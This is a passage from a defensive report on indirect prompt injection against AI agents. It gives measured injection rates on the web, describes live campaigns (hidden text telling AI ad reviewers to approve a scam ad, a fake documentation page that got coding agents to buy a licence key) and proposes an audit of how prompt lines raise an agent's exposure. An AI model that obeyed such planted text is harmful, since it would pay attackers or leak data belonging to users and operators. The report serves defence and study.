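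That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The earlier worked example assumed that one web read in 2,000 contained an attack, about 60 times the per-page rate here. The two rates aren't equivalent, because agents don't pick pages at random. An agent that follows search results may see hostile pages more often than they appear in the archive, or less often if the search engine filters them out.

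Most of the injections also weren't attempts to take over an agent for gain. The researchers found more with two services that scan internet-connected machines, for a combined total of 15,387. They sorted the injections by purpose, and some had more than one.

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
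| Identifying AI bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the agent's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Site owners wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl injections. Text left by visitors, such as forum comments, accounted for only 220 injections on 127 pages, or about one page in 9 million. Outsiders seem to rarely plant instructions on other people's sites on the public web.

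An operator can't apply that rate to an inbox or a ticket queue, because Common Crawl contains little content from behind login pages, where many support agents work. Khodayari and colleagues' count is a minimum even for the pages they searched, since they would have missed injections in other languages, unfamiliar wording, and pages that show hostile text only to AI agents.

Google scanned several Common Crawl snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages each and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no counts, so the rise could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of what it found was unsophisticated, and the few attempts to steal data didn't use the stronger methods researchers had already published.

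Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported in March 2026 that 28.6% of the injections it detected tried to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% tried to destroy data. It didn't report how many injections it detected or how many pages it examined. The ten live examples in Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* have no denominator either. An operator can use these reports to learn what attackers try, but not to estimate *a*.

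Successful attacks seem much rarer than attempts. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reports only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection.

### Whether attackers follow agents

A rise in the total number of attacks doesn't show that attackers are following agents. If they were, attacks would grow fastest on the surfaces where agents were reading more, and nobody has published figures for both attacks and agent reading. Google's 32% figure covers only the public web. The number of agents reading web pages probably rose over the same months, so an agent's chance of encountering an attack each time it reads a page may not have changed.

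There is better evidence that some attackers target agents that do a particular job. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it. The page contained 24 separate attempts to do this. An automated reviewer has to read every advertisement it receives, so the scammer could count on it reading the text, much as Cline's attacker could with an issue title. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked on a deployed reviewer. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 injections promoting job candidates, which similarly rely on recruiters' screening software to read them.

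Two live campaigns found by the security company Zscaler are harder to interpret. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the attackers pushed their pages up the search rankings, which made agents more likely to find them. One page posed as documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. When Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 models, the agent made the fraudulent payment with four of them.

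The first page is well suited to catching a coding agent with a standing instruction to search the web for error messages, but the attackers may have been targeting people and added the text for agents because it took almost no extra effort. Criminals have long manipulated search rankings to reach people, and the same site also tried to cheat human developers.

By July 2026, sellers on underground forums were offering tools that put injections into emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are well suited to attacking an assistant told to summarise the day's meetings, since they can appear in a calendar before the user accepts them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes these tools as experimental and adds that most criminals still target people, because that still works. The advertisements are not evidence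 of how many attacks buyers have carried out.

However, Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, with the highest concentration among sites ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. Attackers who chose sites by traffic alone would prefer the popular ones, but those are harder to plant text on, and a popularity ranking is a poor guide to what agents read.

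Many of the injections are also old. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, so the people who wrote those weren't responding to anything agents began doing in 2025 or 2026. The evidence supports the claim that some attackers write for agents whose job requires them to read a certain kind of text. It doesn't show that attackers switch surfaces when agents change what they read, which is an assumption of the attacker-defender model.

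### Why publicised cases can't give a rate

Researchers can't calculate how often triage agents are compromised because nobody has published how many projects run one or how many issues those agents process. News coverage of a single compromise in a year would look the same whether 500 projects ran such an agent or 50,000, although the rate would be 100 times higher in the first case.

The number of compromises is just as uncertain. People noticed the attack on Cline because it ended in a public release, and adnanthekhan spotted the earlier signs because anyone could read the project's build logs. An agent that quietly forwards a company's customer records may leave nothing for an outsider to find, and the company may not notice either. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent open-source projects and underrepresent private support agents.

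Publicity also depends on who is looking for flaws. Companies that sell security products reported several of these flaws, and they have a commercial reason to look for striking examples and publish them. Aikido, for instance, recommends its own scanner in the article that reports its findings. This motive doesn't make the findings wrong, but the number of disclosures partly reflects how many researchers are working on the subject. Counting articles can also overstate the number of attacks, since the AI Incident Database has five reports on the Cline attack alone.

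Even a complete list of these cases wouldn't show what share of successful attacks is due to operator instructions. This section mostly collects cases in which a standing instruction plausibly led the agent to the hostile text, so the share among them is bound to be high. A fair estimate would have to start from all known compromises of agents, including those where a user pasted in the hostile text or asked for the page containing it, and determine whether each agent would have read the text without the operator's instruction.

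## How to audit the exposure that instructions create

An operator can test in advance whether an instruction leads its agent to read text it would otherwise skip. The operator has the prompt, the logs and real tasks, so it can run the agent on those tasks with and without the instruction and compare what the agent reads. Outsiders investigating an incident can rarely tell whether the agent would have read the hostile text without being told to.

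The audit below is a proposal, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately. For example, Gloaguen and colleagues compared coding agents on the same tasks with and without standing instructions. The audit has six steps:

1. List every line in the prompt, context files and tool descriptions that could steer tool use.
2. Record who can write to what each tool returns.
3. Count the agent's reads on each surface.
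4. Remove or reword one line at a time, rerun the same tasks and count again.
5. Multiply each change in reads by the chance that a read contains an attack, the chance that the agent obeys it, and the cost if it does.
6. Choose a remedy, and repeat the count after every change to the prompt or the model.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, recommends keeping an inventory of what each tool can do, tracing how untrusted text could lead to a harmful action, and testing tools in combination. It also advises companies to reassess an agent that gains new tools, data access, autonomy or execution environments. That list doesn't include rewording the prompt, which can change what an agent reads even if its tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments stay the same.

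### Listing the lines and the writers

The list should start from the full text that the harness sends to the model, since products often add blocks that don't appear in the operator's prompt file. It should also include statements of fact. In Khatri's experiment, a remark that a test suite was slow may have been enough to make an agent run it less often. For each sentence, the operator can ask which tools an agent would use more or less if it believed that sentence.

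The next step is to list who can put text into each tool's results, directly or indirectly. If a single call returns text from several writers, as with the appliance shop's ticket tool, each writer needs a separate row. For most products, it is probably enough to sort writers into three groups: staff, outsiders with an account, and anyone at all.

Operators can test these entries by planting a harmless marker phrase from an outside account and checking whether it appears in the agent's conversation. A test like this could have revealed the hidden channel in Context7.

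### Counting reads

A tool's name often doesn't show what the agent read. Coding agents can use the same shell tool to open a local file, download a web page or list a project's issues. Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model sort shell commands by purpose, such as managing dependencies or running version control, then merged the resulting 334 categories into ten. An exposure audit would instead sort commands by who wrote the text they return, and a person should check a sample of the commands that the model labelled as internal.

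The operator also has to decide what counts as one read. If a search returns the text of 20 pages, that could be one read or 20. Either works, as long as the attack rate in step 5 uses the same unit.

An operator that logs only the main agent's calls would miss anything its subagents read. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment, for example, Claude Code could hand parts of a task to a smaller model, which might search the project and report back.

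### Removing one line at a time

The two versions of the agent should differ only in the line being tested. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) includes the same approach, removing a component and rerunning the evaluation, among the basic methods for evaluating coding agents.

Deleting a line also changes the prompt's length and wording, which can affect tool choice. Rewording the line without changing its meaning is a useful control. If rewording changes the number of reads as much as deleting does, the line's meaning probably isn't the cause.

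The operator should also record whether the agent did its job. Some instructions are worth the exposure they create, and an operator who counts only reads would conclude that they should be deleted.

### How many sessions to run

Suppose an operator wants to detect a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 calls per session. If the calls follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently at a steady rate, the number of sessions in each arm (with and without the line) is approximately:

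n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) / (λ₂ − λ₁)²

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the average calls per session in the two arms. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 390 sessions per arm.

The number of sessions needed depends heavily on the size of the change. For the coding agent in the earlier example, whose issue-thread reads rose from 0.2 to 1.5 per session, the formula gives eight sessions. That is too few for the approximation to be reliable, but a few dozen would be enough. For a rise from 0.002 to 0.003, the formula gives about 39,000 sessions.

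Real calls are often less evenly spread than a Poisson distribution assumes. Running the same tasks in both arms can help, depending on where the unevenness comes from. All four patterns in this table have the same averages, 0.2 and 0.3 calls per session:

| Pattern of calls | Sessions per arm, with different tasks in each | Tasks needed if both arms run the same ones |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson, at the same rate on every task | 390 | 390 |
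| Never more than one call, equally likely on every task | 290 | 290 |
| Bursts of four calls, equally likely on every task | 1,470 | 1,470 |
| One task in ten needs the tool, and the agent averages two calls on it without the line and three with it | 1,310 | 460 |

Pairing tasks removes the variation between tasks but not the agent's randomness between runs, so it helps a lot in the last row and not at all in the others. Support tickets probably resemble the last row, because some need a particular tool and most don't.

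An operator can estimate the pattern by running about 50 tasks in both arms. It can then calculate the variance of the per-task difference in calls and multiply that by 7.84 / 0.01 to get the number of tasks the audit needs. Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for adding tasks, because running 39 tasks ten times each produces 390 sessions but still covers only 39 tasks.

Testing several lines also raises the chance of a false alarm. With four lines and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false alarm could be close to one in five. Lowering the threshold to 1.25% per line keeps that chance at 5% or less, but raises the number of sessions needed from 390 to about 560.

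### A worked audit of a support agent

Suppose the appliance shop audits four lines in its agent's prompt. It replays 1,000 past tickets in a test copy of its systems that issues no real refunds and sends no real emails. It runs the tickets once with the full prompt and once with each line removed in turn. The figures in this example are invented.

The shop first estimates how dangerous each kind of read is. It assumes that an attack placed in a web page does less harm because the attacker probably didn't write it with this shop's refund tool in mind.

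| What the agent reads | Chance that it contains an attack | Chance that the attack works | Cost of a success | Expected harm per read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages in a ticket thread | 1 in 2,000 | 2% | $1,000 | 1 cent |
| Attachments in a thread | 1 in 500 | 5% | $1,000 | 10 cents |
| Web page | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | $500 | 0.1 cents |
| Help-centre article | Close to zero | 2% | $1,000 | Close to zero |

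The next table shows what each line adds per 1,000 tickets, compared with the same prompt without it:

| Line in the prompt | Threads | Attachments | Web pages | Help-centre articles | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Read the ticket thread first." | +350 | +70 | −50 | 0 | +$10.45 |
| "Customers often explain the problem in an earlier ticket." | +90 | +60 | 0 | 0 | +$6.90 |
| "Search the web if you are unsure." | 0 | 0 | +550 | −100 | +$0.55 |
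| "Check the help centre before you quote a policy." | 0 | 0 | −150 | +400 | −$0.15 |

The line about web searches adds the most outside text but very little expected harm. The remark about earlier tickets, which doesn't tell the agent to do anything, adds over 12 times as much expected harm because old disputes tend to have attachments. Someone reviewing the prompt by eye would probably have worried about the web searches first.

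With the full prompt, the agent reads 990 threads, 240 sets of attachments and 600 web pages per 1,000 tickets, for a total expected harm of $34.50. The four lines account for about half of that. The rest comes mostly from threads the agent has to read to do its job, so editing these lines would not remove it.

The shop needed most of its 1,000 tickets to detect the effect of the remark about earlier tickets. The remark raises attachment reads from 0.18 to 0.24 per ticket, and detecting that increase takes about 920 tickets per arm even if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. With 390, the shop could easily have missed it.

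Deleting "Read the ticket thread first" lowers the share of correct answers from 92% to 88%. The shop therefore tries "Look up the order first, and open the thread if that doesn't answer the question." This adds only 80 threads and 15 sets of attachments compared with having no line, and the share of correct answers returns to 92%. For the second line, the shop keeps the wording but changes the ticket tool to return earlier tickets without their attachments. Together, the two changes lower expected harm by $14.15 per 1,000 tickets, to $20.35.

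Whether the audit is worth doing depends on how many tickets the shop handles. The audit replays 6,000 tickets across the five original conditions and one more run to check both changes together. At 10 cents each, they cost $600, which the shop would recover after about 42,000 tickets, not counting staff time. A much smaller shop might do better to complete only the first two steps, which cost almost nothing, and fix whatever looks worst. The full audit might still be worthwhile if a single bad compromise could put the shop out of business, since an average doesn't capture that risk.

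### Choosing a remedy

A sensible order is to start with remedies that work even if the attack goes unrecognised, and end with those that need a filter or a person to catch it.

**Dropping or rewording the instruction** is usually the easiest remedy, and it removes exposure to every attack on the reads the instruction added, including unknown ones. The operator then has to check that the agent still does its job.

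**The operator should send the agent to a source that outsiders can't edit.** The shop does this when it tells the agent to look up the order before opening the thread. The operator should plant a marker phrase in the new source too, because official-looking sources can contain outsiders' text.

**A narrower tool** returns a few fixed fields instead of everything it finds. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* suggests that companies wrap their three to five most sensitive integrations as tools with fixed inputs, run by a separate process that returns only the parsed response. The main aim is to protect passwords and other credentials, but the design also limits how much outside text comes back to the agent. The disadvantages are that the agent can't improvise and that someone has to define a tool for each integration.

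Filters that screen the output have to recognise an attack to stop it. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is a failing grade. McKerchar cites a test by Nasr and colleagues in which human attackers got past all 12 defences. A filter may still be worth buying if it is cheap and the operator doesn't rely on it alone.

**Requiring approval for later actions** leaves exposure unchanged and depends on a person noticing something wrong, which most testers in Anthropic's permission study failed to do. McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and saving human review for rare, irreversible ones. Where a fixed rule is enough, such as refunding only the card that paid for the order, code can enforce it without human approval.

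Costs can change this order. If a programmer can add the refund rule in an hour, the shop should probably do that first.

The remedies also overlap, so the operator should recalculate after each one. A filter that stopped half of the successful attacks through attachments would save the shop $12.00 per 1,000 tickets with the original prompt. After the shop's two changes, the same filter would save only $6.25, because the agent would then read far fewer attachments.

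### Dividing the testing effort

The shop can improve its guess of how likely an attack is to work by planting test attacks. If it can run 1,000 of these, the obvious approach is to divide them in proportion to expected harm with the original prompt. Attachments would get about 700, ticket messages 290, web pages 17 and help-centre articles none.

But even if the attacks failed in all 17 web page tests, their true success rate could be almost 20%, ten times what the shop assumed. The shop ran so few of these tests because it guessed that web pages were safe, so it has too few results to check that guess.

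Setting a minimum number of tests for every surface reduces this problem. If the shop gives each surface 100 tests and divides the other 600 in proportion to expected harm, the totals are about 520 for attachments, 270 for messages, 110 for web pages and 100 for help-centre articles. Even if all 100 attacks on a surface fail, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 3.6%, so a surface where one success would be disastrous needs more tests, however rarely the agent reads it.

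Auditors should save some test attacks until after the remedy is in place. Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records on coding agents and found that improving one part of a system often fails to improve the final outcome. Similarly, a remedy that reduces the number of reads might not reduce compromises if the attacker's text reaches the agent another way.

### Checking capabilities as well as counts

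Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a much quicker check. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The last of these is easy to overlook, because any tool that can load an image or request a web page can also send out stolen information. Willison's example of a single tool that combines all three is GitHub's official server for connecting agents to its site. Through it, an agent could read public issues that an attacker had filed, open private repositories and publish what it found in a pull request (a proposed code change).

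Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Meta says that a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent if a job needs all three. The rule covers more than Willison's trifecta because it also applies to agents that change things without sending data out, such as by deleting records or issuing refunds.

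Meta's main example is an email assistant that a spam message could trick into forwarding the user's private mail. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it in a test environment with no private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person checks the draft. An agent's configuration can also change during a session, so that it browses the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

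These checks take minutes and don't require attack rates. They show which harms are possible, but not how often the agent uses the path that leads to them. For example, the appliance shop's agent fails both checks with or without the instruction "Read the ticket thread first", even though that instruction raises the number of threads it reads from 640 to 990 per 1,000 tickets.

Counting can also find a problem with an agent that satisfies the Rule of Two. Suppose the shop has a research assistant that reads product reviews on the web and writes notes for the buying team, with no access to private data. If its prompt includes "Start with forum posts", it may read many more fake reviews planted by sellers, and the shop may buy worse products. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover less serious outcomes such as misinformation in an answer. Counting the assistant's reads with and without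 that line would show the added exposure.

A capability check can find dangers that never appear in the counts. Suppose the support agent has a tool for opening links but never uses it in 1,000 replayed tickets. Removing lines from the prompt leaves the count at zero, so the audit finds nothing. But an attacker could plant an instruction to open a web address they control, with a customer's details added to the end. Anyone checking for the trifecta would notice the tool, and since the agent never needs it, the shop can remove it.

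Checking capabilities first makes sense because removing one may make some of the measurement unnecessary. Often the operator can't remove one because, as McKerchar points out, people want agents that can read their data, understand outside information and act on it. For those agents, the counts help the operator decide which paths to fix first.

### Objections to the audit

Test tasks may differ from real use. Replaying past tickets helps, but if the agent asks a customer something that the original agent didn't, nobody can answer, and the web pages may have changed since. The operator can instead run the experiment on live traffic, including the line in a random half of sessions. This measures real use, but the operator can't run the same ticket both ways, so the experiment may need several times as many sessions. Live experiments also shouldn't remove lines that protect people, such as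 an instruction to check the dose of a medicine.

Operators also rarely know how often attackers write on each surface. The first four steps don't require those rates, and sometimes the result barely depends on them. In the shop's audit, the line about web searches would be worse than "Read the ticket thread first" only if web pages were more than 17 times as dangerous as the shop assumed.

The shop can also search its stored records of what the agent has read for planted instructions, as Khodayari and colleagues did with web pages. If it found none in 10,000 ticket messages, the shop's guess of 1 in 2,000 would look too high, though the true rate could still be up to about 1 in 2,700. This assumes that the search would have recognised an attack and attackers don't change their habits.

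Removing instructions one at a time can miss interactions between them. If two lines both send the agent to the ticket thread, removing either one may change nothing because the other still works, and the audit would wrongly clear both. A simple safeguard is to add a condition with all the lines removed. If that lowers expected harm by much more than the sum of the separate reductions, some of the lines probably have overlapping effects.

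Another option is to switch each line on or off at random in every session. With four lines and 390 sessions per arm, removing one line at a time takes 1,950 sessions. Random switching takes about 780, because every session provides evidence about all four lines. But it measures each line's average effect across many versions of the prompt, most of which the operator will never use.

Finally, the logs may contain customers' private messages. OpenAI recommends minimising or redacting sensitive content in agent logs. An audit can do this because it only needs to count items by surface and type of writer, which the harness can record during each call before discarding the text. But the operator then can't search old reads for attacks or correct a mistaken category, so it may want to keep the full text of a small random sample for a short time and restrict access to it.

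### What official guidance requires

The US standards agency NIST hasn't yet finished a set of security controls for agents. It is adapting its general catalogue of controls to AI, but the versions for single agents and for groups of agents are still proposals, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026. (The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term.) The only outline NIST has released covers predictive AI. NIST says organisations will be free to use whichever suggestions apply to them.

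Other recent government documents don't fill the gap. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarise public comments on agent security for NIST but set no requirements. Commenters widely agreed that established security practices still matter but need adapting for agents.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directed, so an agent's obeying a planted instruction wouldn't count as one.

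Allied governments mostly advise limiting what agents can do. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand recommended starting with low-risk tasks, giving agents as few privileges as possible and keeping them under human oversight, according to *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026). In August, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026).

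The open community OWASP publishes widely used lists of software risks, which are more relevant to the audit but have no legal force. OWASP (2026) used data from thousands of real incidents to update its ranking of risks for applications built on language models. SC Media reports that prompt injection is still first and excessive agency is now third.

OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents the previous December. It includes tool misuse, and Microsoft's summary of the list names ambiguous instructions as one of the causes. The list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which Aikido describes as granting agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. An operator could follow that principle and still have an instruction that sends the agent to risky text, because reading a ticket thread requires very little autonomy.

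OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* may be the most practical help for an audit. It defines how agent platforms should let outside software inspect an agent's activity and enforce policies while the agent runs. On a platform that follows the standard, an operator could probably count reads through the same connection it uses to block dangerous actions.
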